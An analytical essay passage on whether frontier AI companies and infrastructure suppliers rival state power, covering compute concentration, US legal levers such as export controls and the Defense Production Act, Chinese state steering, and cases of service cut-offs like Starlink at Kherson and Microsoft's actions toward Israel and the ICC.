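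The use of computing power is less concentrated. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the frontier AI divisions of Google and Meta probably used less than half of the world total at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic together accounted for perhaps 15 to 20 per cent. Their share could grow fast, however. If it starts at 20 per cent and their computing power quadruples each year while the world's triples, the share rises by a third annually:

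*share after five years = 20% × (4/3)⁵ ≈ 84%*

Epoch AI offers this as a naive illustration, not a forecast. Spending on AI chips and data centres is already approaching $1 trillion a year. Once the leading companies had absorbed most of the world's supply, they could keep quadrupling only if that spending more than doubled each year.

OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of what they use, which complicates the idea that they are becoming sovereign. Anthropic has committed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon and about $114.5 billion with Google over the next seven to ten years, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026). Amazon and Google are also among Anthropic's largest shareholders, resell its models and compete with it, so Anthropic is not very independent. But these ties also make the concentration of power worse, because a government that moved its business from Anthropic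 to Google would be paying a company that profits from both.

Control within a company can be even more concentrated. Anthropic's prospectus describes a single share that carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on important matters. The company's seven co-founders decide by majority how to vote that share, although an independent body elects most of the board. Daily Sabah reports that the company justifies this structure by saying that reducing AI's risks requires control and capital in fewer hands. The public has no say in the arrangement, so Kris's objection to company directors applies even more strongly here.

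### Gathering and spreading at once

The diffusion view predicts that many parties will hold power that only states once held, while the technopolar view predicts that a few will. These predictions conflict if they are about AI in general, but both can be right about different layers of the technology.

AI capability can spread while a few companies remain at the frontier. The computing power used in training is a rough guide to a model's ability, and the first known model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations was xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025. Epoch AI projects from current trends that about 30 models will have passed that mark by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. But the amount used for frontier language models has been growing about fivefold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), so the frontier will still be limited to a few companies.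 Open-weight models speed up the spread, by an amount that depends on how far they trail the best closed ones.

Which layer matters depends on whether a task requires a fixed level of ability or a lead over someone else. A water utility running software with old, unpatched flaws is vulnerable to any attacker whose model is good enough, a group that grows each year as such models get cheaper. A bank that uses the newest model to find and fix its own flaws may be vulnerable only to someone with a model at least as good. A government could thus face a growing number of weak opponents and a few very strong suppliers at the same time. Measures against one group would do little about the other, since policing suits the opponents and bargaining or regulation suits the suppliers.

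However, concentration does not by itself give a company political power. Stanford HAI notes that a single Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip. This gives TSMC more control over its market than any AI developer or cloud company has over its own, yet Eurasia Group did not include it among its examples of technopolar companies. *Digital Disintegration* argues that private control over the main inputs to AI has driven states to reassert themselves through export controls on chips, bans on foreign platforms and "techno-blocs", coalitions that share these inputs among their members and keep others out.

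## The view that states keep the decisive levers

Some writers think export controls, bans and other government powers decide the outcome whenever a state really wants something from a company. On this view, a technology company exists by permission of a state that can tax it, refuse it a licence, prosecute its managers, seize its property or close it. If the company sues, it has to do so in the state's own courts.

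*The battle for AI sovereignty* (2026), published by ECAEF, a free-market foundation in Liechtenstein, offers a newer version of this view. It argues that AI has reversed "regulatory capture", in which an industry bends its regulator to its own interests, and that the state now captures companies whose technology has become critical. Its main evidence is that OpenAI accepted military use for any "lawful purpose" soon after the Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic for refusing. ECAEF expects AI developers to stay private in name while the state gains strategic control. Governments would not have to win a lawsuit or pass a law for this to happen, because companies have seen that they can be blacklisted for resisting.

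Fried's Hudson Institute report, *Who Governs the Machine?*, similarly describes AI companies as claiming to speak for humanity while working "increasingly at the mercy of" particular national and legal environments. Fried also quotes Pope Leo XIV's 2026 encyclical on AI, in which the pope rejects the assumption that technical power brings a right to govern. Weber made much the same point in distinguishing capability from authority.

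"Capture" seems too strong a word for what happened in 2026. OpenAI agreed to the Pentagon's terms, but Anthropic responded with two lawsuits. ECAEF also counts the weakening of the European Union's AI Act as states asserting their primacy, although it attributes this to competitive pressure and American lobbying. If governments prove their control both by coercing companies and by giving way to them, it is hard to see what could count against the thesis. The broader view is easier to test one lever at a time, because a government that can shut a company down may still be unable to make it provide anything useful.

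### What each lever can do

| Lever | Main legal basis in the United States | Speed | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | Export Control Reform Act of 2018 | Hours to days | Produce anything, or recall software that people have already copied |
| Exclude | Procurement law, including the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 | Days to announce, months to carry out | Prevent sales to private customers |
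| Compel | Defense Production Act, Title I; All Writs Act of 1789 for court orders | Days to issue, longer if the company sues | Guarantee willing or skilled work |
| Inspect | Defense Production Act, Title VII; voluntary agreements | Weeks | Halt a release without some other power |
| Replace or own | Defense Production Act, Title III; negotiated stakes; an act of Congress for a takeover | Months to years | Keep staff who want to leave |

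Export controls are the fastest of these levers. Fried recounts that in June 2026 the Commerce Department restricted foreigners' access to two Anthropic models, and by the next morning both were offline worldwide. American law can treat giving a foreign national access to controlled technology as an export even if that person is in California, so the controls can apply inside the country. They still apply only to foreigners, so a company that could check every user's nationality could keep serving Americans.

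Excluding a company from government business is legally simpler in one respect, because a government mostly has to direct its own buyers and contractors. The pressure on the company depends on how much it earns from them, and the government also loses the product.

Inspection matters mainly because it helps officials decide when to use their other powers. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since rescinded, required developers to report on their training runs and safety tests under the Defense Production Act. Accounts of the order that President Trump signed in June 2026 conflict. Fried writes that it requires companies to give the government access to new models before release, whereas The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* describes a voluntary 30-day arrangement and notes that the order rejects licensing. The difference may be smaller in practice,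 since several AI executives reportedly believe that the government now expects early access regardless of the order's wording.

### Compelling a company to produce

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950 to supply the Korean War. On 24 February 2026, US officials threatened to use it against Anthropic if the company did not accept the Pentagon's terms within days, according to Bloomberg's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026). The next day, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein explained in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (2026) that Title I of the Act contains two quite different powers.

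One power lets the president move government orders to the front of the queue. Agencies use it regularly, including for software. If applied to AI, it would give the government the same product as other customers, only sooner. The other power lets the president force a company to accept a contract. It also lets him allocate materials, services and facilities on whatever conditions he thinks necessary. Presidents have barely used the allocation power since the Korean War, so its limits are uncertain.

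The reach of the second power depends on what the government demands. If it wants Claude without the contract terms that forbid certain uses, it can argue that it is asking for the same model on different terms. Anthropic can answer that the restrictions are part of the product and that it sells no version without them. Rozenshtein thought the breadth of the Act arguably favoured the government here.

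Suppose instead that the government orders Anthropic to retrain Claude so that it no longer refuses. A retrained model looks more like a new product, and a Commerce Department regulation lets companies, by default, reject priority orders for things they do not supply. The government could reply that the Act defines services to include developing critical technology. Anthropic could also object on free-speech grounds if courts treat decisions about training as editorial choices.

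The nearest precedent is the FBI's attempt in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software that would unlock iPhones. A magistrate judge in New York refused one such request, reasoning that Congress had chosen not to give the government that authority. The FBI relied on the All Writs Act, which only fills gaps in courts' procedures. The Defense Production Act expressly lets the government compel companies, so the government would start from a stronger position against Anthropic than it had against Apple.

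No court decided the question. By that Friday, Lawfare reported, the administration had apparently dropped the threat and turned to excluding Anthropic. Rozenshtein had pointed out that a credible threat can change a company's behaviour without an order, but this one did not change Anthropic's. He also found it awkward that the government called Anthropic a supply chain risk while treating it as so essential that the state had to compel its help.

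Even after a clear legal victory, officials could not easily check whether a company's engineers were doing their best work, though they can check within minutes whether it has taken a model offline. If a retrained model performed badly, outsiders would struggle to tell whether the cause was sabotage, indifference or an honest failure. The Act also binds companies rather than their employees, who can resign.

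Even without reluctant engineers, an order cannot quickly create capacity that does not exist. In October 2026, for example, Trump announced that he would use the Defense Production Act to spend $150 million on raising petrol and diesel output. Tom Kloza, an adviser to Gulf Oil, told CBS News in *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas* that American refineries had no spare capacity and took months to bring units back into service. Unlike producing more petrol, copying a finished AI model costs almost nothing, so compulsion should work much better for getting the use of an existing model than for getting the next one.

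The Act has its own legal limits. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), the president must find that a material is scarce and essential to defence, and that meeting the need any other way would cause appreciable hardship in the civilian market. That finding is easier to make for computing capacity than for a model, which anyone with the weights can copy.

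Congress also has to keep renewing the law. It let most of the Act lapse from October 1990 to August 1991, a period that included the Gulf War, and again in October and November 2025, according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense. During a lapse, agencies cannot issue new priority contracts, according to the law firm Haynes Boone. The president signed a stopgap funding law in early September, GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reported. That law moved the expiry date only to 11 December 2026, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026).

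A House bill, approved 41–0 in committee, would extend the Act to 2031 but limit the Title I power to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. The limit might not restrain a president much, since presidents declare national emergencies themselves.

### Replacing or owning a company

Switching suppliers is quick if a good competitor already exists, but building one takes longer. Title III of the Defense Production Act provides loans, subsidies and purchase commitments for this purpose, and the Defense Department asked for about $30.4 billion in funding under the Act for the 2027 fiscal year. That is more than three times what Anthropic spent on computing in the first half of 2026. But the largest items the Congressional Research Service lists are chemicals, minerals and munitions, not AI. Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) objects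 in *The Defense Production Act* that presidents of both parties have turned the Act into a general-purpose tool for subsidising favoured industries.

Outright seizure faces higher barriers. In 1952, the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not take over the country's steel mills during the Korean War without authority from Congress, and a year later Congress let the Act's power to requisition property expire. The Constitution also requires the government to pay fairly for property it takes. Investors valued OpenAI at $1.25 trillion in November 2026, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026), so compensation for that company alone could be about forty times the Defense Department's request.

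The Cairo Review expects Washington to tighten its control over AI companies in stages. The government would first demand information about training and testing, then attach conditions to releases and to who may use a model, and later run classified versions in secure facilities with priority access to chips and power. The companies would stay private but come to resemble traditional arms makers. Seizure would become a serious option only if these steps failed, or after a crisis such as a catastrophic cyberattack or a sudden Chinese lead.

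Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, goes further and says that nationalisation has already begun, because it starts with subsidies, export controls, government contracts and public shareholdings. But many industries receive subsidies and sell to governments without coming close to a takeover, so these are weak signs of one.

The most discussed proposal is for a government stake in OpenAI. Thubron's (2026) *US government could take a stake in OpenAI* reports that the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, first raised the idea with Trump in 2025. In June 2026, Trump said his team would look into giving the public "pieces" of AI companies. In July, the Financial Times reported talks on a 5 per cent stake. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI in talks with US govt for 5% stake* adds that a public investment fund might hold the shares and that the government had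 not confirmed the report. CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that Trump answered "I might" when TIME asked him about stakes in the two companies around the start of October. Anthropic had reportedly held no such talks.

At the November valuation, 5 per cent of OpenAI would be worth $62.5 billion but would give the government little control. The model is the government's 2025 purchase of about 9.9 per cent of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, which came with no board seats. A bill planned by Senator Bernie Sanders would give the government real control. The Decoder's *OpenAI and the Trump administration are negotiating a government stake* describes it as a one-time 50 per cent tax on the shares of the largest AI companies, with voting rights and board seats for the government.

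A small passive stake could even strengthen the company. Kalash warns that a state owning part of an AI developer may become less willing to investigate it or enforce competition law against it. The Decoder compares this risk to the bank rescues of 2008. In Emerson's terms, the government would depend more on the company's success, which helps explain why OpenAI made the offer. Kalash would put any shares in a separate fund without voting rights, kept apart from the ministries that regulate or buy AI.

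### Chips, power and land

Governments also have power over things AI companies need. According to the Cairo Review, American developers want Washington's support on chips, electricity, building permits and access to foreign markets, among other things. Data centres are hard to hide, cannot be moved, and need grid connections that public authorities can delay.

Senate negotiators announced a permitting deal on 30 September 2026, which shows how much of this state control is open to political bargaining. *Beyond The Midterms* (The Legal 500, 2026) reports that the bill would give the federal energy regulator more authority over power lines between states, set a two-year limit on full environmental reviews, and make data centres pay the transmission costs of their electricity demand. Two years is a long time for a company that hopes to multiply its computing power every year, so faster permits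 are very valuable to it.

Controls on electricity and land take effect slowly, though. Refusing a permit limits the models a company can train in two years' time but doesn't affect the one it is running today. To act sooner, a government can go to the cloud company that owns the computers. The Cairo Review suggests that cloud providers may become "quasi-regulators" of AI, because Amazon reportedly alerted officials to the problem that led to the June 2026 restrictions. State control would then depend partly on another large company's cooperation.

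### Weaponized interdependence

A company's strength can add to the state's power instead of being an obstacle that the state uses these levers to overcome. *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), by the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, explains how. Global networks for payments and data tend to form around a few hubs, because each new user gains most by joining where the others already are. Private organisations built many of these hubs for commercial reasons. A state with legal authority over a hub can gather the information that passes through it (the "panopticon effect") or cut an opponent off from it (the "chokepoint effect").

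Their best-known example is SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative whose messaging system banks use to arrange international payments. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury obtained SWIFT's records to trace terrorist funds. In 2012, under American pressure, the European Union required SWIFT to disconnect Iranian banks. SWIFT had spent years trying to stay out of politics, but governments found it useful because it connected almost every bank.

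A frontier AI company with customers around the world could become a similar hub. If a foreign ministry depends on the company, and the company depends on its host state, the host state gains leverage over the ministry that it would not have if the company were weak. The state could order the company to cut off service or, where the law allows, to hand over records of the ministry's queries. A company's growing power over its customers can therefore increase its own government's power at the expense of the customers' governments.

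Alliances can use the same method. In December 2025, nine countries including the United States, Japan and Britain signed Pax Silica, an agreement that ECAEF describes as making access to chips, computing power and frontier models conditional on political alignment. Members come to depend on a shared supply chain, so Washington gains influence over them as well as the power to keep others out.

Farrell and Newman did not think every state could do this. A government needs jurisdiction over the hub and institutions able to use it, and most governments lack one or the other. Using a chokepoint also gives people a reason to avoid it. The Cairo Review argues that the June 2026 restrictions made Chinese open-weight models more attractive abroad because nobody in Washington can switch them off. A host state that values its companies as chokepoints has a further reason for restraint, since damaging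 them would reduce its own reach. This gives the companies some protection, but it does not let them veto the state's decisions.

### China's control of its companies

China is the strongest case of states keeping control. According to ECAEF, its corporate law requires Communist Party committees in major companies, licensing limits what those companies may build or publish, and they have no independent courts where they could resist the state. The Cairo Review calls this "state steering" rather than nationalisation. Officials can use security reviews, data rules, model registration and the allocation of computing power, so they seldom need to seize a company. In November 2020, regulators halted the payments company Ant Group's share sale, which would have been the world's largest, two days before trading was due to begin.

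Chinese law also gives the government access to software flaws. Companies elsewhere usually try to fix a vulnerability before disclosing it widely. Under rules in force since September 2021, a company that provides network products in China must report a vulnerability to the industry ministry within 48 hours of learning of it, often before a fix exists. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, found in *Sleight of Hand* (2023) that the ministry shares these reports with bodies including part of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency. The state may therefore have time to exploit a flaw before users can protect themselves. Microsoft suggested in 2022 that the rules had probably helped Chinese state hackers use more previously unknown flaws, but it did not trace any particular attack to a report.

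China has also tightened its controls on AI companies and their staff. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that the authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States. Later that year, according to the Financial Times, regulators told large technology companies to stop buying an Nvidia chip designed for the Chinese market. After Meta agreed to buy the AI start-up Manus, China's commerce ministry announced in January 2026 that it would review the deal, even though Manus had moved from China to Singapore.

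Yet companies do not always follow the rules. In November 2021, an engineer at Alibaba's cloud business discovered Log4Shell, a severe flaw in software that much of the internet relied on, and reported it to the American non-profit that maintained the code. China's industry ministry complained that Alibaba had not told it promptly, and suspended the business from an information-sharing partnership for six months. The ministry asserted its authority only after the information had gone elsewhere, and the penalty was mild.

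The Cairo Review describes a deeper limit, which it calls a paradox of control. Beijing can compel cooperation more easily than Washington, but China's best AI developers need talented engineers, contact with researchers abroad, paying customers and freedom to experiment. A seized company that lost its researchers could fall behind even with privileged access to state computing power. Officials seem to recognise this, since they emphasise pay, mobility between companies and institutes, and support for private business in their AI plans. In February 2025, Xi Jinping invited Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba and Ant, to a meeting with business leaders after Ma had spent years largely out of public view.

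The Cairo Review also reports no evidence that Chinese AI companies are deeply involved in military work, whereas Anthropic has placed engineers inside the US National Security Agency. Such work in China would probably be secret, so the lack of evidence is a weaker sign of the Chinese companies' independence than it seems.

Many leading Chinese developers publish their models' weights, which has won them users around the world. But when a foreign company runs a copy on its own computers, the Chinese state gets neither of Farrell and Newman's advantages. It cannot cut off that copy, and it does not automatically learn what people ask the model.

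## Whether companies can cut off systems that governments depend on

A satellite or cloud supplier can end a customer's service in minutes, because the customer's equipment does little without a connection to machines that the supplier runs. The supplier may also have to end the service if its host state orders it to. A tank maker can refuse to supply spare parts, but the effect is slower because the tank will take months to wear out and a careful army stockpiles parts beforehand.

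### How a supplier keeps control after the sale

A supplier's most basic means of control is the customer's account. A Ukrainian soldier may own a Starlink terminal, but it works only if SpaceX's network recognises it and carries its traffic. SpaceX can disable the terminal remotely by removing it from the list of valid accounts. Cloud accounts work in much the same way, except that the supplier also has the customer's files on its disks. A ministry can stop the supplier from reading those files by encrypting them with keys that only the ministry holds, but it still can't reach them once the supplier has closed the account.

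A supplier can also restrict service by place or by type of use. Starlink's staff can switch off the terminals in a chosen area. They can also refuse service to terminals moving faster than a set speed, which cuts off a terminal strapped to a drone but not one on the roof of a command post.

Software on the customer's own computers is harder for a supplier to cut off than a cloud service, but most of it accepts updates from the supplier, and an update can remove a function or stop the program altogether. A customer who refuses updates leaves newly discovered flaws unfixed, so the program becomes more dangerous to use over time. Some products are designed to reduce this dependence. Hugh Milward, a Microsoft vice-president, told the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee that Azure Local, a version of the company's cloud, can run disconnected for a time for certain kinds of work (*UK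 trade deal with the US, India and EU*, 2026).

### Starlink in Ukraine

SpaceX supplied Ukraine with its first Starlink terminals early in the war, after a cyberattack that Western officials attributed to Russia had disrupted another satellite operator. By April 2025, Ukraine had received more than 50,000, many from donors such as Poland, Germany and the United States. Its troops used them to fly surveillance drones, aim artillery and talk to each other.

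Around 30 September 2022, during a Ukrainian counteroffensive, Elon Musk told a senior engineer to cut Starlink coverage in areas including Kherson, according to three people familiar with the order cited in *Musk shuts down Starlink service as Ukraine reclaimed territory* (Daily Asian Age, 2025), a reprint of a Reuters investigation. Staff deactivated at least a hundred terminals. Drones watching Russian forces lost their connection, long-range artillery units struggled to hit their targets, and Ukrainian troops failed to surround a Russian position at Beryslav. Panicked Ukrainian officials called the Pentagon but got few explanations.

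SpaceX called the report inaccurate without identifying an error, and Musk had written in March 2025, "We would never do such a thing." The evidence for the outage is stronger than the evidence for its cause. Three people described the order, and four others, including a Ukrainian military official and an adviser to the armed forces, described the blackout from the Ukrainian side. The three sources believed Musk feared that Russia would respond to Ukrainian advances with nuclear weapons, a fear some senior US officials shared. Reuters found no order from Washington and could not establish whether American officials discussed the outage with Musk afterwards. The shutoff prevented a Ukrainian encirclement, but Ukraine later recaptured both Beryslav and the city of Kherson.

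A better-known story from the same month concerns Crimea. Musk's biographer, Walter Isaacson, wrote in 2023 that Musk had ordered Starlink to disable coverage there before a Ukrainian attack on Russian ships. Musk replied that Crimea had never had coverage and that he had refused a request to provide it. Isaacson then conceded that his account was flawed. In Musk's version, SpaceX declined to extend a service, which most suppliers are free to do, whereas at Kherson it reportedly withdrew one that soldiers were using in battle.

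SpaceX also said in September 2022 that it could not keep funding Starlink service in Ukraine and asked the Pentagon to pay, according to *Pentagon confirms it's buying SpaceX Starlink services for Ukraine*. In February 2023, the company's president, Gwynne Shotwell, said it had taken steps to stop Ukraine from using Starlink for offensive purposes such as drone attacks. On 1 June 2023, the US Defense Department confirmed that it had hired SpaceX to provide Starlink services for Ukraine. Defense News (2023) reported that the department would not disclose the contract's cost, timing or length.

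The Pentagon's contract with SpaceX gave the company a paying customer with far more influence over it than Ukraine had. It also made Ukraine's service under the contract depend on Washington's goodwill as well as Musk's. Outsiders can't tell whether the contract forbids SpaceX from restricting coverage during an operation.

In 2026, SpaceX used the same controls in Ukraine's favour. The company prohibits the use of Starlink in Russia, but Russian forces had obtained thousands of terminals on the black market. Evidence of this had emerged in 2024. According to the Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank, Russian developers then began fitting terminals to drones at scale. This extended the drones' range and helped Russia intensify its attacks on Ukrainian supply lines in January 2026.

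SpaceX could not cut off service across the front without also disconnecting the Ukrainian troops who used the same network, according to The Washington Times (2026). Ukraine's defence ministry and the company therefore tried to distinguish Ukrainian users from others. They first blocked terminals moving faster than 90 kilometres an hour, a measure in place by 31 January, according to The Insider. On 2 February, the defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, announced a "whitelist" of approved terminals. Soldiers registered theirs through the army's battlefield management system, and civilians used public service centres or the state's online portal. On 5 February, SpaceX cut off terminals not registered in Ukraine, according to OSW (2026), a Polish research institute.

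Both armies had reasons to misstate the block's effect. *Ukraine says Russian frontline activity drops after Starlink terminals blocked* (bne IntelliNews, 2026) cites a source in Ukraine's General Staff who told a news agency that Russian assaults had declined in some areas. Russia's defence ministry said after two weeks that its drone forces had felt no effect, according to blue News. The ministry's claim is hard to believe because pro-Russian war bloggers, whom it angered, had been complaining of massive outages since the block began. The Institute for the Study of War also judged that the block was already weakening Russian strikes on Ukrainian logistics.

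Ukraine got what it wanted this time. Its government decided which terminals were legitimate and SpaceX enforced the list, much as a grid's engineers carry out a regulator's plan for a shortage. Unlike a regulator, though, Ukraine could not compel the company to comply. TechSpot quotes Musk asking publicly on 1 February whether "more needs to be done", an offer of help that he could have withdrawn.

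### Microsoft and an Israeli military unit

Unlike SpaceX, which reportedly acted at Kherson because of what its customer's army was about to achieve, Microsoft acted in 2025 because a customer had apparently broken its terms of service. On 6 August, The Guardian reported that an Israeli military unit was using Azure, Microsoft's cloud, to store recordings of phone calls from mass surveillance of civilians in Gaza and the West Bank. On 25 September, Brad Smith told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had disabled certain subscriptions held by a unit of Israel's defence ministry, including some cloud storage and AI services. Microsoft continued its cybersecurity work for Israel.

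Smith, Microsoft's president, wrote that the company "is not a government or a country" and that, like any company, it chooses what to offer its customers. To respect the ministry's privacy, Microsoft's reviewers examined the company's own business records, not the ministry's files. They found evidence that supported parts of The Guardian's story, such as how much storage the ministry was using in the Netherlands. Smith acknowledged that the newspaper's sources had information Microsoft could not access. So a supplier can cut off a customer without being able to see what the customer is doing, and may have to act on partial evidence or someone else's reporting.

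No government ordered the withdrawal, and President Trump complained about it, according to Kris. The effect on Israel seems to have been small, because the unit appears to have moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of the first article, weeks before Microsoft acted. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to put them on Amazon's cloud, according to the Guardian text reproduced by the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military answered the newspaper's questions.

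If those sources are right, Israel lost Microsoft as a supplier for its surveillance programme, along with some AI services, but kept its data and probably the programme itself. Stored recordings are fairly easy to move, and another large company sold the same kind of storage. The public has also learned little about what Microsoft's outside lawyers found. Access Now, a digital rights group, and others complained in a joint letter that the lawyers had finished their review but Microsoft had not published the findings as promised.

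### The International Criminal Court

A customer may not be able to tell whether a company is obeying its host state or acting on its own. On 6 February 2025, President Trump signed an order imposing sanctions over the International Criminal Court's investigations of Americans and citizens of US allies such as Israel. The court, based in The Hague, tries people for war crimes and similar offences. The United States sanctioned its prosecutor, Karim Khan, at the same time. American companies may not provide services to a sanctioned person without a licence, and violations can lead to large fines or prison.

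De Martin (2025), in *Trump's sanctions on ICC prosecutor have halted tribunal's work*, quotes an Associated Press report of 15 May 2025 in which court staff said Microsoft had cancelled the email address of Khan, the ICC prosecutor. Khan moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss provider. Microsoft (2025) replied that it had been in touch with the court "throughout the process that resulted in the disconnection" of his account, and that it had never suspended its services to the court as a whole. In that statement, Microsoft did not say who had disconnected him.

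In February 2026, Milward told the British MPs that the decision had been the court's and "not Microsoft's". One of them, Martin Wrigley, replied that Khan had no reason to give up his account and that Microsoft had to follow the sanction. "We did," Milward said, and added that the court could switch its own users on and off. Briefly's *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct US sanction evidence* reports that Microsoft later apologised to the committee for an inaccuracy and asked it to correct the record, but maintains that the court made the decisions about user access.

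It is therefore still unclear whether Microsoft or the court closed Khan's account. Both had reason to, because Microsoft could not lawfully keep serving him and the court needed Microsoft's services for everyone else. In either case, the US government caused the disconnection. The episode is good evidence of a host state's power over a foreign institution, but not of a company's power over a government.

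In October 2026, the United States sanctioned the International Criminal Court itself. The State Department spoke of "crippling its ability to operate", as quoted in Cybernews' *US sanctions on the ICC strengthen the case for European tech sovereignty*. But on the same day, the Treasury issued four licences that exempted much of the court's business. One of them, listed as General License 14 in Mr. Sanctions' *October 9, 2026* (2026), covers telecommunications and enterprise software.

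The licence for salaries, rent and other routine business expires on 7 April 2027, and the State Department may adjust it depending on "meaningful progress" by the court's member countries. The technology licence, which covers cloud storage, cybersecurity and payroll software, has no expiry date, according to National Law Review's *U.S. Sanctions the International Criminal Court Itself*. Peter Harrell, a sanctions scholar quoted by Cybernews, thinks Washington was trying not to give Europeans another reason to leave American suppliers. The court had already switched from Microsoft's office software to openDesk, a German product. Such restraint would fit Farrell and Newman's argument that people learn to avoid a chokepoint once it has been used.

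The licences do not protect people the United States has sanctioned individually. Kimberly Prost, a Canadian judge at the court, began losing access to Amazon and Google services, and banks in two countries cancelled her credit cards. Her French colleague Nicolas Guillou cannot use most digital services. The United States can thus cut off individuals reliably, but in October it was still demanding the progress the sanctions were meant to produce.

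Microsoft has tried to reassure other European customers by promising to fight any order to halt its cloud operations in Europe, and to arrange for service to continue if it begins to lose (Chan, *Microsoft says it will 'vigorously' contest any government orders*, 2025). Under a November 2025 agreement, the German software company SAP will keep Microsoft's services running for government clients of its Delos cloud if a foreign government tries to cut off access, according to Bloomberg's *SAP to Keep Microsoft EU Cloud Running If Trump Orders Shutdown* (2025).

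The SAP agreement is more useful than the promise to sue, because a German operator can keep machines in Germany running during a lawsuit. It would work best in a short crisis, since in a long one the software would stop getting Microsoft's updates unless American law still allowed the company to send them. Neither measure would have helped Khan much, because the sanction targeted a single user and left the service running for everyone else.

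### Failures that nobody intended

The most damaging cut-offs so far have been accidents. On 19 July 2024, the American security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its Falcon software, which monitors computers for signs of intrusion. The update made Falcon try to read 21 inputs when the program supplied only 20, so it read memory it should not have. Because Falcon runs in the core of Windows, the error crashed the whole computer.

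CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but crashed computers could not stay on long enough to receive the correction. Technicians had to restart many of them by hand and delete the faulty file. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million Windows devices had crashed, less than 1 per cent of the total. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, hospitals postponed operations and some American emergency call centres went down. The insurer Parametrix estimated direct losses of $5.4 billion for the 500 largest US companies, excluding Microsoft. Crashes on a small share of computers caused this much harm because the organisations that buy such software tend to be the ones that others rely on.

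Cloud failures spread differently, since the fault is in the supplier's machines and customers can usually only wait. On 20 October 2025, two automated processes at Amazon's data centres in northern Virginia interfered with each other and erased the address that other programs used to find an important database. Amazon took about 15 hours to restore normal service. The monitoring site Downdetector received more than 17 million problem reports worldwide, and British users had trouble reaching the tax authority and several banks. Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons committee that questioned Milward, has described data centres in Virginia as "mission-critical" to parts of the British public sector.

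Nine days after Amazon's failure, Microsoft made a faulty configuration change to the system that directs traffic to its cloud, causing an outage of more than eight hours. The Scottish Parliament suspended business when its electronic voting stopped working. On 18 November, a fault at Cloudflare, which handles traffic for roughly a fifth of all websites, made ChatGPT and X unavailable to many users for several hours.

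None of these companies was trying to influence anyone, and the accidents hurt all of them. The accidents show that governments depend on a few suppliers, but not that those suppliers gain a say in decisions. They also show how much harm a supplier could do on purpose. Milward answered that a company that willingly cut off its customers would not stay in business for long. This is convincing for a general shutdown but less so for a narrow one, because Microsoft disabled services for a single Israeli unit and stayed in business.

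### Whether governments have lost control

Whether a government has lost control depends on what it controlled before. Ukraine never had thousands of communications satellites of its own, so at Kherson it lost a service that it could not have had without SpaceX. Even an unreliable Starlink left its army better connected than no Starlink. A ministry that closes its own data centre and rents from Amazon has given up more, because it used to decide when its systems ran. It may have gained security and lower costs, but it cannot quickly bring the work back in-house.

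The Beryslav episode hardly affects the monopoly on force. Musk gave no orders to soldiers there and claimed no right to do so. He reportedly decided, without holding public office or having a duty to explain himself, that an attack would go ahead without a tool its commanders were counting on, which in Weber's terms is power without authority. The episode comes closest to the "de facto veto" that Andreichyn and Demediuk describe, but the Ukrainian army kept fighting and later took the town.

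Whether a government got what it wanted depended mostly on its alternatives and its power over the company. Ukraine had little of either in 2022 and had to wait for the signal to return. Israel is not known to have used any legal power over Microsoft, but it had another supplier. The United States had the law on its side and cut Khan off from his email without needing anyone's consent. Russia had neither a contract nor legal power, and its army, one of the largest in the world, could not make a private company restore the service.

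Even the United States does not always have the upper hand. It has about $22 billion in contracts with SpaceX, and during a public quarrel in 2025, Trump threatened to end government contracts and subsidies for Musk's companies. Musk responded by threatening to decommission the spacecraft that carries American astronauts and critical cargo, but later retracted the threat. Neither side carried out its threat over the spacecraft, but each could have hurt the other badly, which is the two-way dependence in Emerson's scheme.

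### What rules and contracts can do

Most infrastructure security law deals with attacks and accidents. The European Union's NIS2 directive of 2022 covers 18 sectors, including energy, health, water and cloud computing. Organisations in these sectors must manage their security risks, including those from suppliers, keep backups and plan how to keep operating in a crisis. They must warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning of a serious incident, send a fuller notice within 72 hours and report in detail within a month. Fines for the most important organisations can reach €10 million or 2 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. EU countries had until October 2024 to write the directive into national law, but in May 2025 the European Commission warned 19 of the 27 that they had not fully done so.

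The United States has moved more slowly. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 will require companies to report substantial incidents to CISA within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24, but only once CISA's final rule takes effect. The agency published a draft in April 2024, missed the October 2025 deadline for the final version and moved its target to May 2026. A separate rule, in force since December 2023, requires companies listed on American stock exchanges to disclose a cyber incident to investors within four business days of deciding that it is material.

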